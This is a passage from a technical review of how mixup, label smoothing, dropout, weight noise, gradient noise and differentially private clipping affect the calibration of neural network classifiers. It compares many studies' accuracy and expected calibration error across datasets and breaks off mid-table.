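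Mixup would give an unblended image a target of 1. Test images are not blended, so the network's lower confidence on them must carry over from what it learned about blends. The method does not ensure that confidence falls by the amount needed for good calibration.

### When mixup makes calibration worse

Maroñas, Ramos and Paredes (2020), in *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks*, found that mixup often reduced confidence too much. They trained several residual and densely connected networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and separate datasets of bird and car photographs, labeled by species and model. The bird and car networks had been pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives averages over all networks.

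| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, mixup | ECE, ordinary | ECE, mixup | ECE, mixup with ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 96.0% | 0.034 | 0.044 | 0.016 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | 80.0% | 0.116 | 0.037 | 0.024 |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 96.4% | 0.019 | 0.050 | 0.022 |
| Birds | 78.5% | 79.6% | 0.024 | 0.142 | 0.050 |
| Cars | 86.7% | 86.7% | 0.021 | 0.181 | 0.028 |

Mixup improved calibration only on CIFAR-100, where ordinary training had left a large calibration error. On CIFAR-10, SVHN and cars, the average ECE with mixup was higher than the average error rate, so at least some of the networks must have been underconfident. Maroñas and colleagues suggest that their results disagree with those of Thulasidasan and colleagues because of their use of deeper networks. The amount of overconfidence without mixup seems a better explanation, because the pretrained bird and car networks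 had little to remove.

Maroñas and colleagues proposed a remedy called ARC, which adds the squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each training batch to the loss. Unlike mixup, this ties confidence to how often the network is right. ARC lowered mixup's ECE on all five datasets. However, if the network classifies almost every training image correctly, ARC also pushes confidence towards 1, so they also tried calculating it on held-out images.

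Making a model less confident can help under distribution shift, where confidence tends to rise relative to accuracy. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks, including mammograms, wildlife photographs and tissue samples. They used the same strengths of label smoothing (0.05) and confidence penalty (0.1) for every task. Using both together gave the best-calibrated raw probabilities on shifted data. Better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on ordinary test data, which is what simply lowering confidence would produce.

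### Rejecting uncertain answers

Label smoothing can also make a network's confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, which ECE doesn't measure. This matters in selective classification, where a system accepts the network's most confident answers and refers the rest to a person or another system. Coverage is the share of answers the system accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. At a given coverage, risk depends only on the order of the confidences.

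Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained networks on ImageNet and on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes where the network classifies every pixel. They varied only the strength of smoothing and left out methods such as mixup that also alter the labels. Smoothing sometimes improved overall accuracy but consistently made the most confident answers less reliable. On ImageNet, when at most 1% of accepted answers could be wrong, the smoothed networks could accept almost none.

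The damage was greater on unfamiliar images. Xia and colleagues combined 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes and accepted the most confident 10% of answers.

| Smoothing | Error rate, accepted photographs | Sketches accepted | Error rate, accepted sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 1,148 | 6.4% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 1,666 | 17.8% |
| 0.2 | 3.3% | 2,280 | 24.1% |
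| 0.3 | 3.8% | 2,362 | 27.4% |

Label smoothing of 0.1 improved accuracy over the whole set, but it raised the number of accepted errors from 168 to 470. The network had become relatively more confident about images it was likely to misclassify.

Xia and colleagues trace this to the gradient of the loss. Compared with plain cross-entropy, smoothing of strength a adds a downward push on the largest logit equal to

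a × (probability that the answer is right) − a/K.

With a = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the downward push on the largest logit is about 0.095 for an answer that is 95% likely to be right and 0.050 for one that is 50% likely to be right. If the network starts out equally confident in both answers, smoothing lowers the largest logit more for the answer that is more likely to be right. This would not matter if the network fitted its smoothed targets perfectly, because smoothing keeps the true probabilities in the same order, but real networks fit some images much better than others.

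As predicted, among answers with equal confidence, the smoothed ResNet's wrong answers had larger maximum logits than its right ones, while the difference was small with ordinary training. Xia and colleagues used this pattern to improve the ranking of answers. They subtracted the mean from each image's logits, divided the results by a measure of their overall size, and ranked answers by the largest value. This recovered most of the lost performance for smoothed networks and did little for ordinary ones. The new score only ranks answers and isn't a probability.

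Müller and colleagues' finding about erased similarities may be related, since a network that treats all images of a class alike has less information for identifying doubtful ones, but neither set of experiments tests that link. It is also unclear how far the problem extends to mixup, although Xia and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues' observation that mixup can harm selective classification too.

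### Smoothing that depends on the example

One response is to soften targets only where the network should be less certain. Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2026), in *FedLAS*, adjust label smoothing for each image at each training step. They estimate the network's confidence from the size of the image's features, and a second component detects whether the network is overconfident or underconfident on that image. They report lower ECE than recent alternatives on standard and fine-grained image datasets, while maintaining accuracy.

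*Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (Horowitz and Gal, October 2026) leaves the labels unchanged and smooths the predictions. Its method, NeSCal, first trains the network normally until it has learned useful features, then links each training example to the ten examples with the most similar features. For the rest of training, it penalizes the network for giving linked examples different probabilities, usually weakening the penalty over time. NeSCal adds no random noise, but it addresses the same weakness of uniform smoothing.

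Horowitz and Gal prove when averaging two neighbours' confidences helps. Let a₁ and a₂ be the chances that the two answers are right, and e₁ and e₂ the errors in their confidences. If both examples have the same predicted class, averaging lowers the expected squared error exactly when

(a₁ − a₂)² < average of (e₁ − e₂)² over training runs.

Suppose both answers are right 80% of the time, but one has a confidence of 0.95 and the other 0.75. Averaging gives 0.85 for both and cuts the summed squared error from 0.025 to 0.005. If both confidences are 0.95, averaging changes nothing. The method can therefore remove errors that differ between neighbours, but not overconfidence that they share.

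The table gives test cross-entropy for the image experiments, in which Horowitz and Gal tuned every method on validation data.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary | Label smoothing | Focal loss | NeSCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.207 | 0.229 | 0.182 | 0.184 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet | 0.197 | 0.184 | 0.157 | 0.175 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.878 | 0.897 | 0.846 | 0.803 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet | 0.879 | 0.839 | 0.768 | 0.776 |
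| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1.470 | 1.482 | 1.496 | 1.413 |

NeSCal beat ordinary training in all five cases, while label smoothing was worse than ordinary training in three. NeSCal also improved cross-entropy on three tabular and three text datasets, but by only 0.4% to 1.3%, compared with 4% to 12% on images. It compared least favorably with other methods on ECE before later correction, as the theory would suggest. After temperature scaling, it had the lowest cross-entropy in seven of the eight image and tabular comparisons.

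Horowitz and Gal found that linking examples at random gave higher cross-entropy than linking true neighbours in all three tests, so the similarity between neighbours matters. With NeSCal, confidence also separated right from wrong answers better than with ordinary training in all five image experiments, whereas Xia and colleagues found the opposite for label smoothing. These results are good evidence that NeSCal improves what the network learns as well as lowering its confidence.

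### Wrong labels already in the data

Annotators' mistakes are fixed, unlike fresh label noise, so their effect on confidence depends on whether the network has memorised them yet.

Zhao, Chen and Oymak (2020), in *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence*, randomly replaced each training label in half of the CIFAR-100 classes with 30% probability. They trained a Wide-ResNet on this data and tested it on correct labels. On the corrupted classes, accuracy was 68.9% and average confidence was 62.7%. On the clean classes, accuracy was 76.8% and average confidence was 78.1%. The wrong labels made the network underconfident only on the corrupted classes.

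The reason is similar to the one for label smoothing. If 30% of the cat photographs have wrong labels, a network that learns the overall pattern gives "cat" a probability of about 0.7, even for photographs that clearly show cats. Zhao and colleagues found that with 30% label noise in all classes, validation accuracy peaked at epoch 61 of 200, compared with epoch 172 for clean labels. Choosing the network from epoch 61 means using it before it memorises the wrong labels.

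The effect of label noise on calibration changes with longer training. Before a network starts to fit the wrong labels, its confidence is well below its accuracy on both training and test images. Once it memorises those labels, it gives wrong answers with high confidence on the mislabelled training images. It can still be underconfident on the correctly labelled ones, and its average confidence on test images may be close to its accuracy. This may help explain why Kallel and colleagues saw calibration worsen with real annotation errors over 300 epochs, while Zhao and colleagues, who stopped training earlier, saw underconfidence.

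More recently, *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) showed how ECE can hide such a change in a classifier trained on labels from a language model, some of which were deliberately corrupted.

| Wrong labels | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None added | +6.6 points | 0.070 |
| 10%, random | −4.6 points | 0.064 |
| 20%, random | −12.3 points | 0.131 |
| 20%, between easily confused classes | −7.2 points | 0.089 |
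| 40%, random | −24.3 points | 0.244 |

With 10% wrong labels, ECE was almost unchanged, although the classifier had gone from overconfident to underconfident. Each corrupted setting had only one training run. The data used to fit the temperatures after training also contained wrong labels, so the experiment can't separate their effect on training from their effect on the fitted temperatures.

*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) reports that methods for correcting confidence are more sensitive to label noise than training is. If a ten-class network is right 90% of the time but 20% of the held-out labels are wrong at random, the network's answers match only about 72% of those labels. A correction fitted to them would lower average confidence to about 0.72, leaving the network underconfident by about 18 percentage points even if its original confidence was correct.

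## Experiments with noise in activations, weights and gradients

When researchers add noise to activations or weights and average the predictions of many noisy copies at test time, a lower ECE can come from better weights or from the averaging alone. The difference matters because averaging 64 copies takes about 64 times as much computation per prediction. The clearest way to separate the two effects is to test the same trained weights twice, once as a single network without noise and once with predictions averaged over noisy copies.

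### How averaging changes confidence

Suppose a two-class network puts one class's logit 4 above the other's, which gives a confidence of 0.982. If noise raises or lowers this gap by 3 with equal probability, the confidence becomes either 0.999 or 0.731, with an average of 0.865. For an easier input with a gap of 8, the same noise lowers the average confidence only from 0.9997 to 0.9966.

Dividing both gaps by one number can't do this, because the number that brings the first confidence to 0.865 brings the second to 0.976. Averaging can therefore lower confidence mainly on doubtful images, provided the noise doesn't affect the logits of easy images much more than those of doubtful ones. The effect is stronger when the copies predict different classes. But the procedure doesn't match the reduction to the error rate, so averaging can also lower confidence too far.

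### Dropout during training and at test time

Ordinary dropout acts only during training. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) proposed keeping dropout on at test time. The network then processes each input many times, with different activations switched off each time, and averages the probabilities.

Two papers compared test-time dropout with ordinary SGD training. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim et al., 2024) used a dropout rate of 5% and averaged 32 passes. *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (Singh, Wongso et al., 2025) averaged 64 passes.

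| Study | Dataset and network | Accuracy, SGD | Accuracy, test-time dropout | ECE, SGD | ECE, test-time dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 91.9% | 91.9% | 0.040 | 0.008 |
| Singh and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 90.9% | 92.3% | 0.039 | 0.010 |
| Singh and colleagues | CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 64.9% | 64.9% | 0.096 | 0.074 |
| Singh and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST, LeNet | 89.6% | 89.7% | 0.022 | 0.013 |

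ECE was lower with test-time dropout in all four comparisons, and accuracy hardly changed in three of them. But the comparisons changed both training and testing, and none included a network trained with dropout and tested without it, so it's unclear which change lowered ECE.

There is little direct evidence on dropout used only in training, and it isn't encouraging. In *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it on Scitail, a similar task with science sentences. As the dropout rate rose from 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.3, accuracy fell from 78.6% to 77.2% and 74.2%, while ECE rose from 0.084 to 0.108 and 0.152. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence rose slightly as it made more errors.

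On MNLI itself, raising the rate from 0.2 to 0.3 increased ECE from 0.046 to 0.063. The ECE of 0.187 at a rate of 0.1 is hard to interpret, because overconfidence alone can't produce an ECE above the error rate, which was 13.2%.

Stochastic depth, which also acts only during training, lowered ECE in the comparison by Guo and colleagues, but mostly by raising accuracy. None of these results shows that activation noise alone makes a single network well calibrated.

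### The IVON optimiser

The evidence on weight noise is better, because Shen and colleagues tested the same trained weights with and without averaging. Their optimiser, IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), learns a Gaussian distribution for each weight. It stores the distribution's mean m and an estimate h of how strongly the loss curves as that weight changes. The standard deviation of the noise is

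σ = 1/√(N × (h + δ)),

where N is usually the number of training examples and δ is the strength of weight decay. Weights get less noise where the loss curves more steeply. At each training step, IVON does the following:

1. It draws a random set of weights θ by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to m.
2. It computes the gradient g of the loss on a batch of examples, at θ instead of m.
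3. It multiplies g by (θ − m)/σ² to get a rough estimate of the curvature for each weight.
4. It blends the new gradient and curvature estimates into running averages, with a correction that keeps the variance of the noise positive.
5. It subtracts α × (average gradient + δm)/(h + δ) from m, where α is the learning rate.
6. It recalculates σ from the new h.

The third step works because the gradient at θ is approximately the gradient at m plus c × (θ − m), where c is the curvature. Multiplying by (θ − m)/σ² and averaging over the noise removes the term with the gradient at m, since the noise averages to zero, and leaves c. So IVON can estimate curvature from the gradient it already computes for training. Training ResNet-20 with IVON took as long as with SGD or AdamW.

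After training, a user can keep only the mean weights m, which form an ordinary single network, or draw many sets of weights from the learned distribution and average the predicted probabilities.

### Mean weights against 64 samples

The table compares SGD, IVON's mean weights, and the average over 64 samples from the same IVON distribution. PreResNet-110 is a variant of the 110-layer ResNet.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy, SGD | Accuracy, mean weights | ECE, SGD | ECE, mean weights | ECE, 64 samples |
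|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 76.6% | 77.3% | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.022 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-20 | 67.2% | 67.9% | 0.059 | 0.069 | 0.018 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-121 | 70.7% | 72.7% | 0.131 | 0.119 | 0.022 |
| CIFAR-100 | PreResNet-110 | 74.2% | 75.2% | 0.137 | 0.136 | 0.030 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 74.5% | 74.5% | 0.113 | 0.152 | 0.021 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-20 | 51.1% | 50.7% | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.060 |
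| Tiny-ImageNet | DenseNet-121 | 56.6% | 58.5% | 0.126 | 0.046 | 0.035 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | PreResNet-110 | 59.4% | 60.9% | 0.176 | 0.053 | 0.049 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 61.4% | 62.4% | 0.138 | 0.150 | 0.019 |

Without averaging, noisy training helped PreResNet-110 a great deal on Tiny-ImageNet, lowering its ECE by 0.123. If the network was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence dropped by about 11 percentage points. On ImageNet, noisy training made little difference, and most of the improvement came from averaging.

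On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 trained with IVON's weight noise and tested at its mean weights had worse calibration and cross-entropy than one trained with SGD. Accuracy stayed at 74.5%, but ECE rose from 0.113 to 0.152 and test cross-entropy from 1.08 to 1.28. Average confidence therefore rose by about 4 points, again assuming overconfidence in every bin. Averaging the IVON network's predictions over 64 samples of the weights cut ECE to 0.021 and cross-entropy to 0.91.

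Shen and colleagues also tested four networks on CIFAR-10, where the mean weights had an ECE of 0.034 to 0.045 and averaging gave an ECE of 0.008 to 0.010. Across all thirteen comparisons, the mean weights had a lower ECE than SGD in eight, a higher ECE in four and the same ECE in one. Averaging gave a lower ECE than the mean weights in twelve of the thirteen.

The bad results are consistent with the theory of weight noise, since noise of a fixed size can even increase margins. ResNet-18, the largest network in the experiments on small images, had a higher ECE with mean weights than with SGD on all three datasets. Perhaps the network could enlarge its margins enough to make the noise harmless, but Shen and colleagues didn't test this.

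IVON adjusts its steps to the curvature as well as adding noise, so comparing its mean weights with SGD measures the effect of the whole training method rather than of noise alone. The choice of baseline matters even more. On ImageNet, AdamW had an ECE of 0.066, so IVON looks much better against AdamW than against SGD.

### How much noise, and how many copies

Averaging made calibration worse in one case. On Tiny-ImageNet, it raised the ECE of the small ResNet-20 from 0.020 with mean weights to 0.060. The network had little overconfidence to remove, so averaging probably made it underconfident.

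Shen and colleagues chose IVON's settings on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20 and kept them for the other small-image experiments. On CIFAR-10, they also varied the starting value of h. The table shows some of these values converted to the starting noise σ. The ECEs appear to be for averaged predictions.

| Starting noise σ | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 91.7% | 0.060 |
| 0.010 | 92.4% | 0.019 |
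| 0.006 | 92.7% | 0.007 |
| 0.003 | 92.5% | 0.025 |
| 0.002 | 92.3% | 0.033 |

Accuracy varied by only one percentage point, but ECE varied almost ninefold. ECE was close to SGD's 0.040 with very little noise and rose again with too much, most likely because the model became underconfident. The starting value of h has a lasting effect because IVON updates h slowly, and with the settings used here, about 13% of that value remains after 200 epochs.

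Other results on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20 support the view that averaging matters more than noisy training. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained separately from different starting points. An ensemble of five networks trained with ordinary SGD, without added weight noise, had an ECE of 0.014, compared with 0.040 for a single network. Accuracy also rose from 91.9% to 93.6%, so the ensemble did more than lower confidence.

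Averaging over weight noise doesn't always improve calibration, though. Bayes by Backprop, an older variational method, had an ECE of 0.053 with 64 samples, which was worse than SGD. Combining five separately trained IVON models improved cross-entropy from 0.219 to 0.179 but raised ECE from 0.008 to 0.029, probably because confidence fell too far.

### Later tests of weight noise

Singh and colleagues reran IVON on three image datasets. They tuned its settings on Fashion-MNIST and used Shen and colleagues' settings for the larger datasets.

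| Dataset and network | Accuracy, SGD | Accuracy, mean weights | ECE, SGD | ECE, mean weights | ECE, 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet | 89.6% | 90.7% | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 90.9% | 89.2% | 0.039 | 0.045 | 0.028 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 64.9% | 59.9% | 0.096 | 0.092 | 0.071 |

Averaging helped again in all three cases, but by much less than in the original experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The mean weights were slightly better calibrated than SGD's on two datasets and slightly worse on the third. The two studies' networks aren't fully comparable, since DenseNet-121 with IVON's mean weights reached 72.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100 in the original experiments and only 59.9% in the rerun. Still, the rerun suggests the very low ECEs reported in 2024 depend on details of the set-up.

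Singh and colleagues also measured how well the networks' outputs separated familiar images from those of another dataset. For the CIFAR-10 network and photographs of house numbers, the AUC was 0.830 with the mean weights and 0.836 with averaging. For the CIFAR-100 network and Tiny-ImageNet, it was 0.702 with both methods. Averaging barely improved this separation, although it improved calibration on the original datasets.

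More recent work looks at why noisy training changes the weights. Plain gradient descent tends to reach a sharpness of about 2 divided by the learning rate, above which its steps become unstable. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (2025) reports that weight noise keeps sharpness lower and improves test accuracy. Lower sharpness and higher accuracy are not in themselves evidence of better calibration.

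In *Characterizing the Edge of Stability in Variational Training Without Priors* (2026), networks trained with one random draw of the weights per step had lower sharpness than networks trained the standard way, and better accuracy, cross-entropy and ECE on corrupted images. Averaging the gradient over more draws per step consistently reduced accuracy. The number of draws does not change the average loss being minimized, so part of the benefit must come from the randomness of the individual steps. Shen and colleagues found the opposite for IVON on CIFAR-10, where more draws per step improved accuracy and cross-entropy. IVON also uses the draws to estimate curvature, which may explain the disagreement.

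### Batch size and learning rate

SGD's own noise grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the batch size, so changing either tests the effect of gradient noise. Most such experiments measure only accuracy. *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Elsen and De, 2020), one of the most careful, trained a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 9,725 steps at each batch size and searched for the best learning rate each time. Accuracy fell from 94.9% with batches of 2,048 images to 92.5% with batches of 16,384. Large batches did worse on test images even when they reached a lower training loss, so slower learning doesn't explain the difference.

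Carrell and colleagues argue that calibration improves whenever the gap between training and test error narrows. If they are right, small batches should improve calibration. But that gap only limits overconfidence, so ECE could still rise or fall.

The few experiments that vary batch size and measure calibration weren't designed to isolate gradient noise. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2022) tests a training loss that compares average probabilities with class frequencies within each batch. Calibration was best with batches of about 64 or 128, but the differences were small. Batch size also affects how precisely this loss measures those frequencies.

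*Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) describes a method that adjusts gradients when the main loss and a calibration loss conflict. Batches of 32 and 64 gave better calibration on corrupted images than batches of 128, and batches of 512 did clearly worse. With batches of 32 and 64, however, the program combined several batches before each step, so every step still used 128 images. The smaller batches therefore didn't make the steps noisier, and more likely improved calibration by making conflicts between the two losses easier to detect.

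Evidence on the learning rate is just as indirect. Guo and colleagues saw test cross-entropy climb after cutting the learning rate tenfold, which also reduced the gradient noise about tenfold. Less noise may have allowed overconfidence to grow, but a lower learning rate also helps a network fit its training images more closely. Smith and colleagues found that noise improves accuracy mainly early in training, and that lowering the learning rate later often helps. So a schedule chosen for accuracy may remove most of the noise just when overconfidence tends to develop.

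### Private training and gradient clipping

Differentially private training adds a large amount of Gaussian noise to the gradients to limit how much anyone can learn from the finished model about whether a particular record was in the training data. The standard method, DP-SGD, computes a separate gradient for each example, clips (shortens) any whose length exceeds a set limit, averages them, and adds noise in proportion to the limit.

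Zhang and colleagues found that private models were poorly calibrated, even though this noise makes memorisation harder. For image tasks, they trained a final layer on top of a pretrained network, and for text tasks they fine-tuned RoBERTa. Food101 is a set of food photographs, and SST-2 is a set of film reviews labelled as positive or negative.

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, private | ECE, ordinary | ECE, private | Private ECE ÷ error rate |
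|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.0% | 79.5% | 0.079 | 0.090 | 44% |
| Food101 | 82.5% | 75.8% | 0.035 | 0.154 | 64% |
| MNLI | 86.4% | 82.8% | 0.070 | 0.166 | 97% |
| SST-2 | 93.2% | 89.2% | 0.043 | 0.105 | 97% |

On the text tasks, the private models were almost certain of nearly every answer. Their lower accuracy doesn't explain this, because a large difference in ECE remained when Zhang and colleagues stopped ordinary training early to match the private models' accuracy. In another test, they replaced many of the MNLI training labels with random ones, so that the ideal confidence was at most 60%, but the private model's confidence was still close to 100%.

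Overfitting doesn't explain the private models' high ECE either, because it was similar on training and test data. Carrell and colleagues' argument from the gap between training and test error doesn't apply here, because it depends on ECE being close to zero on the training data.

Zhang and colleagues traced most of the miscalibration to clipping. On a simple two-class problem, raising the clipping length from 0.1 to 1 and then 10, at the same level of privacy, hardly changed accuracy but greatly improved calibration. With RoBERTa on MNLI, the same change lowered ECE only slightly. Training with the noise but without clipping lowered ECE sharply and raised accuracy.

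A small calculation shows how clipping can cause overconfidence. Suppose a two-class network gives 100 examples the same confidence p and is right about 90 of them. If the features have length 1, each right answer has a gradient of length 1 − p that raises the confidence, and each wrong answer has one of length p that lowers it. They balance when

90 × (1 − p) = 10 × p,

which gives p = 0.9, the correct confidence. If clipping limits every gradient to a length of 0.1, the right side becomes 10 × 0.1 and the balance moves to p = 0.989. Clipping weakens the large gradients from confident mistakes, which would otherwise hold confidence down. The added noise has an average of zero, so it doesn't move this balance directly.

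### Changing the clipping rule

Bu, Wang and Long (2021), in *On the Convergence and Calibration of Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, had already tested a different clipping rule on a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. Their "global clipping" discards any gradient above a length limit and multiplies the rest by the same factor. This keeps the relative sizes of the remaining gradients and gives the same privacy guarantee.

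| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.3% | 0.139 |
| Private, standard clipping | 47.6% | 0.200 |
| Private, global clipping | 43.5% | 0.033 |

The exact error with standard clipping is uncertain, because Bu and colleagues also give that network's confidence as 75.3%, which would mean an ECE of at least 0.277. Global clipping still made a large difference.

The ECE of 0.033 is much better than that of ordinary training, but the noise may not be the reason. The network was also 18 percentage points less accurate, so it may not have learned enough to become overconfident. Global clipping also makes the gradients smaller while the noise stays the same size, so the noise was stronger relative to the gradients. The comparison can't separate the effect of this stronger relative noise from that of the undistorted gradients.

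The improvement didn't carry over to every task. Zhang and colleagues found that global clipping lowered ECE from 0.154 to 0.102 on Food101 but left it at about 0.167 on MNLI.

Bu and colleagues explain their result by the similarity between their training method and Langevin dynamics, which samples weights from a Bayesian posterior by adding noise to gradient descent. However, a single trained network is only one sample, so it doesn't get the benefit of averaging over many. Zhang and colleagues tested a private version of Langevin dynamics on seven tasks, and on every task it was less accurate and had a higher ECE than standard private training.

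There is therefore very little direct evidence on whether adding Gaussian noise to gradients improves calibration. The run without clipping by Zhang and colleagues suggests that this noise needn't cause overconfidence. To show that it reduces overconfidence, an experiment would have to vary only the amount of noise, without clipping, and compare networks of similar accuracy.

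## A comparison of noise types under equal tuning

Most of the experiments so far tested one or two kinds of noise, each with its own network, baseline and amount of tuning, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Ferianc and colleagues ran the broadest direct comparison. They tested noise on images, text and tables of data, and gave every method the same tuning budget.

### How the comparison worked

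They used seven categories of noise: inputs, labels, activations, weights, gradients, mixup, and "model noise", which periodically shrinks all the weights and adds small random values to them. Three of the other methods are also new here:

- AugMix passes an image through short random chains of operations, such as changes of contrast or position, and blends the results with the original.
- ODS changes an input in a direction chosen to vary the network's outputs.
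- DropConnect switches off random connections.

For each dataset and network, Ferianc and colleagues first tuned the learning rate and weight decay without noise. They kept those settings and ran 50 tuning trials for each kind of noise. They then took the settings from the trial with the lowest cross-entropy on held-out validation data and retrained the network with three random seeds. Noise was active only during training, so the results don't involve averaging over noisy copies.

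To summarise the results, they ranked the methods on each dataset and counted how many places each finished above or below the network without noise. Ranks make results comparable across datasets but do not show the size of each effect.

### Images

The table gives results for a small fully connected network on SVHN and for ResNet-18 on the other two datasets. The networks without noise were trained without data augmentation.

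| Noise | SVHN ECE | CIFAR-10 error rate | CIFAR-10 ECE | Tiny-ImageNet ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.131 | 12.0% | 0.040 | 0.164 |
| Crops and flips | 0.064 | 5.4% | 0.019 | 0.065 |
| AugMix | 0.048 | 7.5% | 0.012 | 0.049 |
| Mixup | 0.028 | 11.0% | 0.054 | 0.163 |
| Label smoothing | 0.087 | 11.9% | 0.051 | 0.295 |
| Dropout | 0.053 | 8.9% | 0.045 | 0.103 |
| Gaussian, inputs | 0.132 | 12.0% | 0.042 | 0.160 |
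| Gaussian, activations | 0.131 | 11.4% | 0.055 | 0.148 |
| Gaussian, weights | 0.134 | 10.5% | 0.065 | 0.150 |
| DropConnect | 0.125 | 12.2% | 0.049 | 0.155 |
| Gaussian, gradients | 0.148 | 16.4% | 0.060 | 0.236 |
| Model noise | 0.109 | 10.7% | 0.044 | 0.108 |

Random crops and flips, which Ferianc and colleagues call weak augmentation, halved ECE on CIFAR-10, and AugMix cut it to less than a third. If these networks were overconfident in every bin, average confidence rose from about 92% without noise to 94% with AugMix and 97% with crops and flips, and ECE fell because accuracy rose by more than confidence did.

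Gaussian noise in the weights had the opposite effect on CIFAR-10, lowering the error rate by 1.5 percentage points but raising ECE. Under the same assumption, this implies that average confidence rose by about 4 points, which fits the theory that weight noise of a fixed size can increase margins. Gaussian noise in the gradients increased the error rate on all four image datasets (the fourth is CIFAR-100) and ECE on three of them.

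The Tiny-ImageNet results probably reflect underconfidence. Without noise, the network's ECE fell from 0.164 on ordinary test images to 0.101 on corrupted ones. Distribution shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which can lower ECE if the network is underconfident. Label smoothing would worsen calibration in an underconfident network, as it did here, and augmentation would improve it by making the network more confident as well as more accurate.

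### Tables, text and regression

On tabular data, almost every kind of noise improved ECE, while error rates changed little. The best methods overall were model noise, label smoothing and dropout. On Adult, a set of census records, ECE fell from 0.035 to 0.010 with dropout and 0.015 with model noise. The largest change, on the Toxicity dataset, was less convincing. The network without noise was wrong 47% of the time and had an ECE of 0.458, so it was almost certain of every answer. Dropout halved the ECE but raised the error rate to 57%, and the ECE had a standard deviation of 0.168 across seeds.

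For text, Ferianc and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a transformer on NewsGroup (news texts in 20 topics) and SST (film reviews). Dropout, label smoothing and ODS did best on error rate, cross-entropy and ECE combined.

| Noise | NewsGroup ECE, convolutional | NewsGroup ECE, transformer | SST ECE, convolutional | SST ECE, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.051 | 0.035 | 0.140 | 0.116 |
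| Dropout | 0.072 | 0.023 | 0.115 | 0.074 |
| Label smoothing | 0.038 | 0.041 | 0.091 | 0.103 |
| ODS | 0.026 | 0.080 | 0.118 | 0.147 |
| Mixup | 0.051 | 0.025 | 0.078 | 0.118 |
| Dropout and label smoothing, tuned together | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.089 | 0.080 |

No single kind of noise lowered ECE in all four cases, though dropout and label smoothing tuned together did.

The study also covered regression, where a network predicts a number and a variance, and is overconfident if the variance is too small. For predicting ages from photographs, dropout reduced the negative log-likelihood from 27.0 to −1.35, while the squared error hardly changed (0.03 without noise and 0.04 with it). Dropout therefore fixed the variance without improving the predicted numbers.

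*Regularisation in neural networks* (Opperman, Bosman and Malan, 2026) also found that the best method depends on the data. It compared ways of limiting overfitting on ten datasets, and many of these methods made performance worse. The study measured how well networks classify new data but did not measure calibration.

### Rankings under distribution shift

Ferianc and colleagues tested the same image networks on 19 kinds of corruption, such as snow, fog and blur, at five strengths each. They compared the methods' rankings on ordinary and corrupted images using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. For error rate, tau averaged 0.857, meaning about 93% of pairs of methods kept their order. For ECE, it averaged 0.496, or about 75% of pairs, and on Tiny-ImageNet it was only 0.118. Good calibration on ordinary images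 is therefore not a reliable guide to choosing a method for corrupted ones. On tabular data, the ECE rankings agreed much more closely, with a tau of 0.901.

The table gives ECE on the corrupted images, and on black-and-white sketches of the Tiny-ImageNet classes.

| Noise | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.156 | 0.164 | 0.074 | 0.101 | 0.087 |
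| Crops and flips | 0.079 | 0.159 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.181 |
| AugMix | 0.060 | 0.063 | 0.114 | 0.158 | 0.201 |
| Mixup | 0.035 | 0.073 | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.073 |
| Label smoothing | 0.106 | 0.095 | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.053 |
| Dropout | 0.066 | 0.189 | 0.086 | 0.201 | 0.347 |

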